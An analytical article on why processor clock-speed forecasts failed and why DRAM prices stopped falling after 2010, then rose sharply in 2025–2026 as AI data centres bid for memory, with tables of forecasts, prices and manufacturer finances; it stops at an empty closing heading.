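Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of clock speed that continues to 2016. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, cites the roadmap's 2002 update for 2001 onwards. Full editions of the roadmap came out in odd years, with smaller revisions in between. The table compares the clock speeds in the 2001 and 2003 editions, as given by Kahng and by ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), with the peak speeds of Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chips around each date.

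| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Intel desktop chip | 2001 edition ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.0 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 6.8 |

The forecast was nearly right for 2004 but almost seven times too high for 2016. Even the 6.2 GHz desktop chip of 2024 was slower than the 2001 edition had projected for 2007. Muehlhauser and Rieber pointed out in 2014 that growth had fallen far short of Kurzweil's chart.

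Clock speed projections were still fairly accurate shortly before they failed. A July 2001 news report on the chip-design site Design & Reuse gave the 1999 edition's projections as 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 3.5 GHz for 2004. Intel's fastest chips reached 2.0 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2004, so the five-year-old forecast for 2004 was slightly too low.

The roadmap recognized these limits. Kahng's slides describe both power and speed as running out, and call for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. The 2001 edition had already slowed the expected growth from a doubling every two years to one every three, and every five after 2010. But companies used the roadmap as a set of targets, and Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions. The figure of 28.8 GHz partly described what the industry wanted its suppliers to make possible, but Kurzweil's chart used such figures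 as a forecast.

A more cautious scenario in the same slides was much more accurate. It came from the roadmap's 2000 update and assumed clock speed would rise only through shorter transistor gates, so that it doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 0.6 GHz in 1999, those rates give 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014. Intel's desktop chips reached 3.9 and 4.4 GHz in those years. The match is partly luck, since the same scenario gives only 1.4 GHz for 2004, but the scenario did leave out the gains from shorter pipeline stages, which were about to end.

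Later editions lowered the forecast in steps. The 2007 edition assumed that power would stay flat and that clock speed would rise by at most 25% per generation. ITRS (2013) forecast growth of about 4% a year, close to what has happened since. It also included a chart of how its clock speed forecasts had changed.

### More cores instead of a faster clock

In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4, and in 2005 it began selling multicore desktop chips, which had two complete processors, called cores, on one piece of silicon. *Looking Back and Looking Forward* attributes the change to chip power, the end of Dennard scaling and the time signals take to travel along wires.

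The power formula shows why two slower cores can be better than one fast one. Over the range where a faster clock needs a proportionally higher voltage, power grows with the cube of frequency, so running a core 20% faster takes 73% more power. Running it 20% slower cuts its power to 51% (0.8³). Two cores at 80% speed use about as much power as one at full speed, and together they can do 1.6 times the work. Kahng listed this saving in 2002, and added that designers can reuse the same core and that a chip with a faulty core can still be sold.

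*CPU DB* found that individual cores also did more work per cycle with each new design, even after allowing for clock speed and for cache, the fast memory on the chip. Benchmarks can exaggerate this improvement. Scores on one test program rose 18-fold on the same hardware purely because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, got better at optimising it. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plotted 9,161 results from a standard processor test between 2017 and 2024. The fitted straight line rises by about 1.1 points a year, which would be a shrinking percentage, but it is hard to tell a straight line from a slow exponential with seven years of scattered results.

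Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n cores, and the rest must run on one, the program runs

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as on a single core. The last column below assumes that a new chip has 16 cores instead of eight, at the same price and the same speed per core.

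| Share of work that can run in parallel | Speed-up on 8 cores | Speed-up on 16 cores | Fall in hardware cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 16.0 | 50% |
| 99% | 7.5 | 13.9 | 46% |
| 90% | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6% |

A measure such as instructions per second per dollar usually adds up all the cores, so it describes the first row. By that kind of measure, computing power per dollar was still on its old trend in 2014, ten years after clock speed stalled. Buyers got the full benefit if they ran web servers, which handle thousands of separate requests, or graphics and AI programs, which repeat the same arithmetic on large blocks of data. If each step of their program needed the result of the one before, they got only the improvement in a single core.

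## DRAM prices before 2025 and why their fall slowed

For about half a century, the price of computer memory fell tenfold roughly every five years. After 2010 it fell more slowly, at a rate that would take 14 years or more to cut it tenfold. The main cause was that DRAM memory cells were harder to shrink than the transistors in a processor, and each smaller version cost more to build.

Most evidence on memory prices comes from John McCallum, a retired computer science professor who compiled a list of prices from 1957 onwards. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) republishes his list up to 2023, adjusted for inflation, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends it from mid-2024 using Amazon prices.

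### What McCallum's prices measure

Each point in the series is the cheapest retail price per gigabyte that McCallum found at the time. Stanford warns that these are not contract prices, average prices or confirmed sales. A server maker that buys millions of modules under contract pays a different price. A retail price also covers the module's circuit board and the shop's margin.

The series also mixes products. It starts in 1957, thirteen years before Intel introduced the first commercial DRAM chip, so the early points are for older technologies such as magnetic core memory. Later points cover five generations of DDR, the standard for ordinary computer memory. The cheapest gigabyte on sale often belongs to an older generation, so a newer one may not appear in the series until years after its launch.

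These limits hardly affect the rate measured over six decades, in which the price fell roughly a trillionfold. But over five or ten years of slow decline, one shop's clearance sale can noticeably change the measured rate.

### How much the fall slowed

*Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, published in 2020 by the research group AI Impacts, compares McCallum's series with average prices from Objective Analysis, a market research firm. The table shows its rates of price decline, calculated in 2020 dollars, and the halving times they imply.

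| Dataset | Type of price | Fall per year, whole period | Halving time | Fall per year from 2010 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, 1957–2018 | Cheapest retail | 36% | 1.6 years | 15% | 4.3 years |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | Average | 33% | 1.7 years | 12% | 5.4 years |

After ten years at 15%, memory would cost 17 times as much as after ten years at 36%.

The datasets may not be independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts read the Objective Analysis figures off a published graph, did not know their original source, and noted that they might draw on McCallum's list.

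The slowdown was also sharper than it appears in the table, because the long-run rates include the slow years after 2010. The average price fell 33% a year over the whole period, so it must have fallen about 40% a year between 1991 and 2010.

No one could tell from prices alone whether the slowdown would last, because the decline had slowed before and then sped up again. In the index that Tuomi cites, prices fell by only 19% a year between 1986 and 1996, then began falling faster.

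### Was the price flat for a decade?

Some researchers have gone further and said the fall had ended. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described DRAM's cost per byte as "flat for over a decade". *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that paper, described 15 years of stagnation.

Li and colleagues cite the AI Impacts analysis as the source of their chart, but that analysis stops in 2019. At the rates it gives for the period since 2010, the price would fall by 72% to 80% in ten years. The decline is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that starts in 1957, because the fall from 2010 to 2018 takes up only about a twentieth of the chart's height.

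Inflation explains little of the disagreement. US consumer prices rose about 1.8% a year from 2010 to 2018, so without adjusting for inflation the two falls would be about 13.5% and 10.5% a year.

The measured rate of decline depends heavily on which years are compared, because memory prices move in cycles. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks the price of the 16-gigabit chip, which holds two gigabytes. The chip cost around $3 a gigabyte when it reached high volume in about 2016, rose to nearly $5, and was back to about $3 by 2024. Comparing only the first and last years would show no change, or a fall of about 3% a year after inflation.

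The same article also says that the DRAM price fell tenfold in a decade, or 21% a year. Both statements could be true of the same price only if nearly all of that fall came before 2016, so they probably describe different prices.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that a gigabyte of DDR4 memory cost 46% less in 2025 than in 2022, a fall of 19% a year. This figure covers only three years and one type of memory, but it is inconsistent with a flat price.

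Overall, the evidence suggests that prices kept falling until 2025, much more slowly than before and with some years of increases.

Dayo and colleagues may still be right that newer manufacturing processes make memory cells smaller but no cheaper to produce. Outsiders can't check this directly because makers don't publish their cost per cell. But it is unlikely to be true of the whole period since 2010. In McCallum's data, the price fell by almost three quarters between 2010 and 2018. If costs had not fallen too, the price drop would have wiped out the makers' profits, but they made record profits in 2018. Costs may have levelled off since then.

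### Chip capacity and bit density

The slower fall in prices followed slower growth in the number of bits on a chip. The economist Kenneth Flamm dates the classic pace, a quadrupling of bits every three years, from the mid-1970s. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2011), capacity doubled only every two years from 1998, and only once in the four years from 2006 to 2010.

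The table lists some milestones. Its dates for 1982 to 2003 come from the trade magazine New Electronics, and its last two rows come from Ma and Patterson.

| Capacity of one chip | Year | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 1970 | |
| 256 kilobits | 1982 | 1.5 years |
| 256 megabits | 1998 | 1.6 years |
| 1 gigabit | 2003 | 2.5 years |
| 8 gigabits | 2014 | 3.7 years |
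| 32 gigabits | after 2024 | more than 5 years |

Until 1998, part of the growth in capacity per chip came from larger chips. New Electronics reports that the 256-megabit chip of 1998 had more than four times the area of the 256-kilobit chip of 1982 and cost over seven times as much after inflation. Capacity grew 1,024-fold in those 16 years, so bit density grew at most 256-fold, which is a doubling every two years.

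DRAM makers could not keep selling larger and more expensive chips. They built experimental gigabit chips in the 1990s, but these were too big to produce economically. The first commercial gigabit chips, in 2003, were smaller than the first 256-megabit chips five years earlier, so density had more than quadrupled. Capacity per chip grew more slowly than before only because chips had stopped getting bigger. The later slowdown was more serious because density itself was growing more slowly.

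Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*, measured the trend from datasheets published between 1970 and 2021 for 58 chips by 19 makers. Capacity grew at an exponential rate of 0.341 a year up to 2000 and 0.278 a year from 2000 to 2020. If these are continuous rates, like μ in Farmer and Lafond's formula, capacity grew 41% a year in the first period and 32% in the second, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years. The earlier rate is lower than Flamm's, perhaps because the survey includes ordinary chips as well as the largest of their time.

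That is only a modest slowdown, although the paper describes a marked one since 2010. An earlier paper on the same datasheets, *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022), gives the same two rates but calls the growth relatively consistent. An average over 2000 to 2020 doesn't show how much growth slowed, because it combines the faster 2000s with the slower 2010s.

*The Memory Wall* makes a much stronger claim, that density only doubled in the decade to 2024, compared with about a hundredfold per decade when growth was fastest. Measurements of the memory cells can help check this. In *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, Choe compared line widths across process generations at the three largest makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. For many years, each new Micron generation had reduced line widths to between 0.75 and 0.85 of their previous size. In the 1z generation, from around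 2019, all three makers reduced them only to about 0.92, and Choe expected the ratio to stay above 0.9 for the next three generations.

Cutting a memory cell's linear dimensions to 0.92 of their previous size reduces its area to 0.85 (0.92²) and raises density by 18%. Makers introduced about five generations in the decade to 2024. If each generation cut the dimensions to 0.92, density would rise 2.3-fold over the decade, and if each cut them to 0.90, it would rise 2.9-fold. The earliest cuts were probably larger, which would raise the total a little.

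An article by the circuit-board company ALLPCB gives a much higher estimate of density growth, about 23% a year from 1999 to 2023, or eightfold in a decade. Capacity per chip took more than ten years to grow fourfold, so if density had risen eightfold in a decade, the largest chips would have shrunk to less than half their area. The article also wrongly equates a doubling over eight years with growth of 32% a year, when the correct figure is 9%.

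A two- to fourfold rise therefore seems most likely, which makes the claim of a doubling somewhat too pessimistic. Even a threefold rise works out to 12% a year, compared with about 41% when density doubled every two years.

### How a DRAM cell stores and returns a bit

A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor. A full capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. The transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline, which many other cells share. The chip reads a cell in four steps:

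1. It sets the bitline to a middle voltage, usually half the supply voltage.
2. It switches on the cell's transistor, and charge flows between the capacitor and the bitline until their voltages are equal.
3. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares it with an unused neighbour and drives the small difference to a full high or low voltage.
4. The full voltage flows back into the capacitor and restores the charge that the reading disturbed.

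The change in the bitline's voltage in the second step has to be large enough for the amplifier to detect. Woo, Elsasser and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, a tutorial by engineers from Rambus and Samsung, give it as

ΔV = (V_S − V_B)/(1 + C_B/C_S)

Here V_S is the voltage stored in the cell, V_B is the starting voltage of the bitline, and C_S and C_B are the capacitances of the cell and the bitline. *The Memory Wall* puts C_S at 6 to 7 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads) and C_B at more than 30. With C_S at 6.5, C_B at 30 and a supply of 1.1 volts, a full cell moves the bitline by 0.55/5.6, or about 98 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance would reduce this signal to 54 millivolts.

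The amplifier also introduces an error, because it relies on pairs of matching transistors and no two are exactly alike. Woo and colleagues put this error at a few tens of millivolts. Smaller transistors match less well, so the error grows as the signal shrinks.

Charge also leaks out of the capacitor, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell about every 32 milliseconds. A smaller capacitor with the same leakage loses its voltage sooner.

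Designers could strengthen the signal with shorter bitlines, which have less capacitance. But shorter bitlines need more sense amplifiers, and the cells already occupy only about half the chip.

### Why a narrower capacitor has to be taller

Capacitance depends on plate area, so makers save space by building the capacitor as a tall, thin cylinder. Its plate area is roughly π times its width times its height.

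Suppose a new generation of DRAM shrinks the width and height of each cylindrical capacitor to 0.71 of their old values. The plate area and capacitance both fall by half (0.71² is about 0.5). *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (Nair, 2017) explains that the maker has to double the height of the shrunken cylinder to restore the capacitance. The cylinder is then 1.41 times as tall as the original and 0.71 times as wide, so the ratio of height to width has doubled.

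By 2024, DRAM capacitors were about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide, with a height-to-width ratio approaching 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, a drinking straw 5 millimetres wide would be half a metre tall.

Makers avoided some of this growth in capacitor height by accepting less capacitance. Nair assumed that a cell needed about 25 femtofarads, but Choe found less than 10 in the 1z generation and the one after it. Better sense amplifiers made the weaker signals readable by first measuring and canceling their own error. Makers can't reduce capacitance much further, because they want to stay above 6 or 7 femtofarads.

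Thinning the insulator would also help, but it is already only 6 or 7 nanometres thick and leaks more as it gets thinner. Choe expects further shrinking to require new insulating materials, such as strontium titanate.

### Why smaller cells stopped getting much cheaper

To make the capacitors, a factory etches billions of deep holes into each chip. Each hole has to be straight and narrow all the way down, or it will miss the transistor below or merge with its neighbour. A deeper hole needs a thicker protective mask, which is harder to pattern finely. The factory then coats every hole with several defect-free layers, each a few nanometres thick. As these steps get harder, each wafer needs more machine time and more expensive equipment.

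The transistor also became more complicated. A short channel leaks current, so makers lengthened it by routing the current down into the silicon and back up, and later wrapped the gate around a fin. Dayo and colleagues name this transistor and the etching of the capacitor as the main obstacles to cheaper DRAM.

Some of the density gain goes towards correcting errors. Reading one row of cells repeatedly can flip bits in nearby rows, a fault called RowHammer. Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which bits flipped after about 69,200 activations of a row in chips from 2010 to 2013, but after only 4,800 in chips from 2019 and 2020. DDR5 chips, the current generation, have 6.25% extra storage for error correction.

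As with transistors, the cost per bit falls only if density rises faster than the cost of a wafer. In an example with invented round numbers, the old process turns a $4,000 wafer into 2,500 gigabytes of working memory.

| | Wafer cost | Working gigabytes per wafer | Cost per gigabyte | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | $4,000 | 2,500 | $1.60 | |
| Density doubles, wafer cost rises 15% | $4,600 | 5,000 | $0.92 | −42.5% |
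| Density rises 20%, wafer cost rises 15% | $4,600 | 3,000 | $1.53 | −4.2% |
| As above, but working chips fall from 90% to 86% | $4,600 | 2,867 | $1.60 | about 0% |

The second row resembles DRAM in its best decades, when a 15% rise in wafer cost made little difference. In the third row, the same rise cancels most of the gain. If a new generation arrived every two years and saved 4.2% each time, the cost would take about 33 years to halve. In the last row, a slightly lower yield removes the saving. Makers may still adopt such a process because it lets the same factory produce more bits and can reduce power use.

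### Why logic circuits escaped this limit

Logic circuits, which do a processor's calculations, don't have to store a minimum charge. A logic gate connects its output to the power supply or to ground, so a slightly weak input still produces a full-strength output, and errors don't build up from one stage to the next. The signal from a DRAM cell, by contrast, comes entirely from its own capacitor.

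Logic also has limits, such as the leakage and heat that stopped clock speeds from rising, but chipmakers can shrink it without building ever taller structures. *The Memory Wall* puts recent gains in logic density at 30% to 40% every two years.

SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, has shrunk more slowly than the logic around it. Each SRAM cell holds its bit in a pair of circuits that have to match closely, and tiny differences between transistors disrupt that match. According to Li and colleagues, SRAM cells have barely shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation.

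### Vertical transistors

Engineers describe a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line on the chip. DRAM cells occupied 8F² until 2007 and have occupied 6F² since then. The smallest possible flat layout is 4F², because each cell needs the width of a line and a gap in both directions. To fit in that space, the transistor has to stand upright, with the bitline below it and the capacitor on top.

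A 4F² cell takes up a third less area than a 6F² cell, so the same area could hold up to 50% more cells. But if cells occupy half the chip, the whole chip shrinks by a sixth, and density rises by only 20%.

Makers could gain more by putting the supporting circuits underneath the cells. Woo and colleagues describe doing this by making the cells and circuits on separate wafers and bonding the wafers together. The extra wafer and the bonding add cost.

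The Chinese maker CXMT demonstrated a chip with vertical transistors and 4F² cells in late 2023. *The Memory Wall* suggests that CXMT moved to this design early because it was struggling to print finer lines, while the three largest makers could still shrink the older design. A maker can make this change only once, and after that a flat chip can gain density only from narrower lines or less space for supporting circuits.

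### 3D DRAM

3D DRAM would stack many layers of cells within a single chip, whereas HBM is a stack of finished DRAM chips. HBM fits more memory beside a processor, but the stacking doesn't make the bits cheaper. *The Memory Wall* put the price of HBM per gigabyte at three or more times that of ordinary DDR5.

In 3D DRAM, the capacitors lie on their sides, so they can be long without making each layer tall. But a capacitor lying down covers far more of the chip than one standing up, so makers need many layers to match the density of a flat chip and still more to beat it. Flash memory already stacks its cells in more than 300 layers, but its cells don't need a large capacitor.

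Woo and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that 3D DRAM could have more than 100 layers, hold over four times as much data as today's chips, and cost less than a quarter as much per bit. That would make up for about a decade of slow progress. But the technology was still under development, and one of the presenters works for Samsung, which hopes to sell it. A year earlier, Dayo and colleagues had written that its cost was unknown. Building 100 layers without defects could be as hard as etching today's capacitors.

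Other designs have no capacitor. One stores the charge on the gate of a second transistor, using a material that leaks very little. Choe expected new cell types like this around 2028 or later.

Other types of memory have so far been poor substitutes for DRAM. Woo and colleagues estimate that resistive memory, which stores bits as high or low electrical resistance, costs about as much per bit as DRAM. It takes about three times as long to read and wears out after a million to a billion writes, while DRAM can survive more than 10¹⁶. Li and colleagues therefore propose using it only for data that programs read often and rarely change.

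Without a new design, DRAM makers can increase supply substantially only by building more factories, which takes years. Rapid growth in density used to ease shortages by lowering the cost per bit, but it was no longer doing so when demand from AI data centres pushed prices up in 2025.

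## Why DRAM prices rose in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, large buyers were paying about six times as much for ordinary DRAM as in the summer of 2025. Prices rose because AI companies wanted more memory than the few makers could produce and paid far more to get it. The cost of making DRAM had not risen much.

The DRAM market was weak when 2025 began. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes quarterly estimates of contract prices. Its *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (December 2024) forecast that prices for conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, would fall 8% to 13% in the first quarter. Phones were selling poorly, and notebook makers had already stocked up in case of new import tariffs.

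### Spot, contract and retail prices

Large buyers, such as cloud companies and PC makers, agree on contract prices with memory makers for a quarter or longer. Traders and smaller manufacturers buy chips for immediate delivery at spot prices, and consumers pay retail prices for finished modules. All three prices rose, but by different amounts and at different times.

Spot prices rose the most. According to Tom's Hardware's *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall*, a 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DDR4 chip cost around $3.20 in about March 2025 and $74 in April 2026, or 23 times as much. A chip of the same capacity from the newer DDR5 generation cost only $37. According to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), the big makers were cutting production of older memory, and Taiwanese makers could not expand DDR4 output fast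 enough to replace it. Spot sales are a small fraction of all memory sold, so the 23-fold rise is a poor guide to what most buyers paid.

The table shows TrendForce's estimates of contract prices for conventional DRAM. The last column compounds the midpoints of the latest estimates, with the third quarter of 2025 set at 100.

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Latest estimate | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|
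| Q4 2025 | +8–13% | +45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | +55–60% | +90–95% | 284 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +58–63% | 456 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% | 526 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +10–15% | 592 |

TrendForce badly underestimated the start of the rise. In September 2025, its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that contract prices would peak late that year and decline from early 2026 as new capacity came into use. In October, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for the fourth-quarter increase to 18–23%, less than half the increase TrendForce later reported. On 5 January, its *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026) forecast a first-quarter rise of 55–60%, and four weeks later the firm raised that forecast to 90–95%.

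The price of a single chip rose similarly. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites contract prices for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip of $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The September price is equivalent to $24 a gigabyte, compared with about $3 in 2024 for memory from chips of that capacity.

Spot and contract prices briefly moved in opposite directions. In April 2026 spot prices fell by about 5%, while TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by around 60% that quarter. Distributors that had stockpiled chips near the peak began selling them when small module makers could no longer pass on the cost. Google had also announced TurboQuant, a compression method that it said could cut one large use of memory in running language models to a sixth or less. Some stockpilers sold because they worried that data centres might need fewer chips. Contract buyers kept signing long-term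 agreements.

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit averaged about $675 in US shops in late November 2026 and that the price was still rising. That is about $21 a gigabyte, slightly less than the September contract price of the bare chips, perhaps because shops were selling modules made from chips bought earlier. TechSpot reported that in August the computer scientist Daniel Lemire charted memory prices per unit of capacity and found them back at 2007 levels.

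### Price rather than volume

The research firm Counterpoint estimated that global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 4.69 times its level a year earlier. TechRadar reports that the number of bits shipped rose only about 4%, so the average price per bit was about 4.5 times as high (4.69/1.04).

If the 4% is growth on the previous quarter rather than the previous year, the price rise was probably somewhat smaller. But TrendForce's contract estimates for the same four quarters compound to a 5.3-fold price rise for conventional DRAM, and cheaper HBM held down the overall average. Counterpoint put the overall average at $1.90 a gigabit, nearly double the price of server memory at its 2018 peak, which was about $1.

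Micron's accounts help separate the market price of DRAM from its production cost. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) gives the company's DRAM revenue and gross profit for the quarter it reported in June 2026, and how much each grew over the year. Subtracting gross profit from revenue gives the cost of the memory sold.

| Micron's DRAM business | Same quarter a year earlier | Quarter reported in June 2026 |
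|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.1 billion | $31.3 billion |
| Gross profit | $3.3 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Cost of memory sold | $3.8 billion | $4.0 billion |

Micron's revenue rose by about $24 billion from a year earlier, while its costs rose by only about $0.2 billion. Gross profit rose from 47% of revenue to 87%. Unless Micron sold far less memory, its production cost per gigabyte hardly changed, so almost all of the price increase went to gross profit.

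### Why buyers kept paying

In a shortage, the price rises until enough buyers give up or buy less. How far it has to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up 1%. Suppose that at the old price buyers want a fraction s more than makers can supply. If ε is constant, the price must rise by a factor of

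(1 + s)^(1/ε)

A gap of 16% raises the price by 16% if the elasticity is 1, but to 4.4 times its original level (1.16¹⁰) if the elasticity is 0.1. These elasticities are illustrative, but they show how a modest shortage can multiply the price if buyers hardly respond to price changes.

Companies building AI data centres were buyers of this kind. A server can't run without memory, and a company that has already paid for processors and a building loses money while they sit idle. TrendForce reported that cloud companies were more willing than other customers to accept price increases, and that the others had to accept them too to get any supply.

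AI also increased demand for ordinary memory. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on servers with general-purpose processors and DDR5 modules. Making memory for these servers takes up factory capacity that could otherwise be used for PC and phone memory. Consumers made most of the cuts in purchases, and TechRadar puts the fall in phone and PC shipments at about 20%.

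Data centres economised a little on memory. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) found some server buyers switching from 96 or 128 gigabyte modules to 32 or 64 gigabyte ones. But the same buyers were stocking up for 2027, which raised demand further.

### Why supply grew so slowly

By the second quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' inventories were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

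DRAM makers had also moved some of their factory capacity to HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer. HBM chips are stacked, and the vertical connections through the stack take up part of each chip's area. One bad layer can also ruin the whole stack. In 2024 Micron said that HBM3E, the generation then entering production, took about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. At that ratio, a maker that moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM produces 6.7% fewer bits in total. In July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that HBM and another type of AI memory module were taking up a growing share of wafers and limiting the supply of ordinary server modules.

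Replacing those bits takes years. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis by SemiAnalysis, describes factories that cost billions of dollars, take several years to build, and then need more time to reach full output. Makers can get more bits from existing factories by upgrading them to a finer process. Samsung's newest process produces about 70% more bits per wafer than the one two generations before it. At one generation every two years, that is about 14% a year, and a new process yields fewer working chips at first. For much of the industry's history, according to *Memory Mania*, density doubled roughly every 18 months. At that pace, upgrades alone could have closed a 16% gap in about four months if makers had applied them to all their wafers.

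In July, TrendForce forecast that the supply of standard server modules, measured in bits, would grow by only 15–20% in 2027, well short of the growth in server processor shipments.

Few companies can add DRAM capacity. Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s and three or four today. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, a combined 87% (박 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

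A large maker has less to gain from expanding than a small one because extra supply lowers the price of everything it already sells. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.1 and one maker adds 1% to world supply. The price falls by nearly 10%, and the extra memory sells for about 0.9% of the market's previous revenue. Samsung would lose about 3.6% of that revenue on its existing sales, so it would be worse off. Taiwan's Nanya, with about 2% of the market, would lose only 0.2%, so it would be better off. Over several years, the case for restraint is weaker than this calculation suggests, since buyers have more time to adapt and rivals can take the sales that a cautious maker gives up.

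Makers also became more careful about expanding after the slump of 2018 and 2019, Patel and colleagues write. Most of a factory's cost is spent before it opens, so its owner keeps running it in a slump as long as prices cover day-to-day costs, which adds to the glut. Micron planned to invest about $27 billion in its 2026 financial year, only slightly more than the $25.4 billion in cash its operations brought in during a single quarter. That fits a cautious strategy, though spending more could not have added new factories immediately.

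Some reports suggest that DRAM makers were also holding back memory they could have sold. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if DRAM makers supplied less to module makers and other small customers and more to cloud companies.

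### Why HBM became cheaper

HBM, the type of DRAM most closely tied to AI, cost less in mid-2026 than a year earlier. According to Counterpoint, the new generation, HBM4, was late, so makers were still selling mostly HBM3E, whose price had dropped (ICT Business, *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*). TrendForce had predicted that drop in October 2025, because all three makers were competing to sell HBM3E and buyers had plenty in stock.

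Contract timing also mattered. SK hynix, the largest seller of HBM, had signed long-term agreements earlier than its rivals, at prices that later proved low. Its share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 26% in a year, although its revenue tripled.

The price gap between HBM and ordinary memory soon became too small to make up for the extra wafer capacity HBM needs. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. If it needed three times the wafer capacity per bit, a wafer of HBM3E brought in at least a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. A rise of much more than a third in DDR5 prices would remove that advantage, and contract prices nearly tripled over the following winter. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of DDR5 server modules, according to TrendForce estimates cited in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing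 Power Over AI Firms*.

Makers could then demand more for HBM, since they could use the wafers for DDR5 instead. TrendForce's estimates suggest that they had begun to do so by the end of the year. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) shows that including HBM lowered the average contract price rise in the third quarter, from 13–18% to 8–13%, but raised it in the fourth, from 10–15% to 15–20%. Part of that change may come from HBM4 making up more of the total. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. AI chip makers were therefore facing the same price rise as other buyers, but at a later date.

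### Earlier price rises

DRAM prices have risen sharply several times before. Memory was scarce in 1988, after a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan led to minimum prices for Japanese chips. The shortage eased in 1989. Patel and colleagues describe the four main episodes since then.

| Price rise | Main source of demand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Windows PCs, which needed about four times as much memory as earlier PCs | Oversupply by 1995–1996; prices fell more than 60% |
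| 2009–2010 | Smartphones and early cloud data centres | Price of common DDR3 memory fell 46% between the first half of 2010 and November |
| 2017–2018 | Cloud servers | Oversupply from late 2018 |
| 2020–2021 | Computers and online services during the pandemic | Prices peaked in 2021 |

Most of these booms turned into slumps within one or two years. High profits paid for new factories, which opened around the time demand slowed. Companies announced about 50 chip factories in 1995 and 1996, as the shortage was turning into a glut. During the pandemic, buyers also ordered two or three times what they needed to be sure of getting enough, so makers could not tell how much of the demand was real.

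By December 2026, the current rise had lasted as long as most earlier rises. If contract prices first fall in early 2028, as TrendForce expects, the rise will have lasted almost three years.

### A cycle or a lasting change

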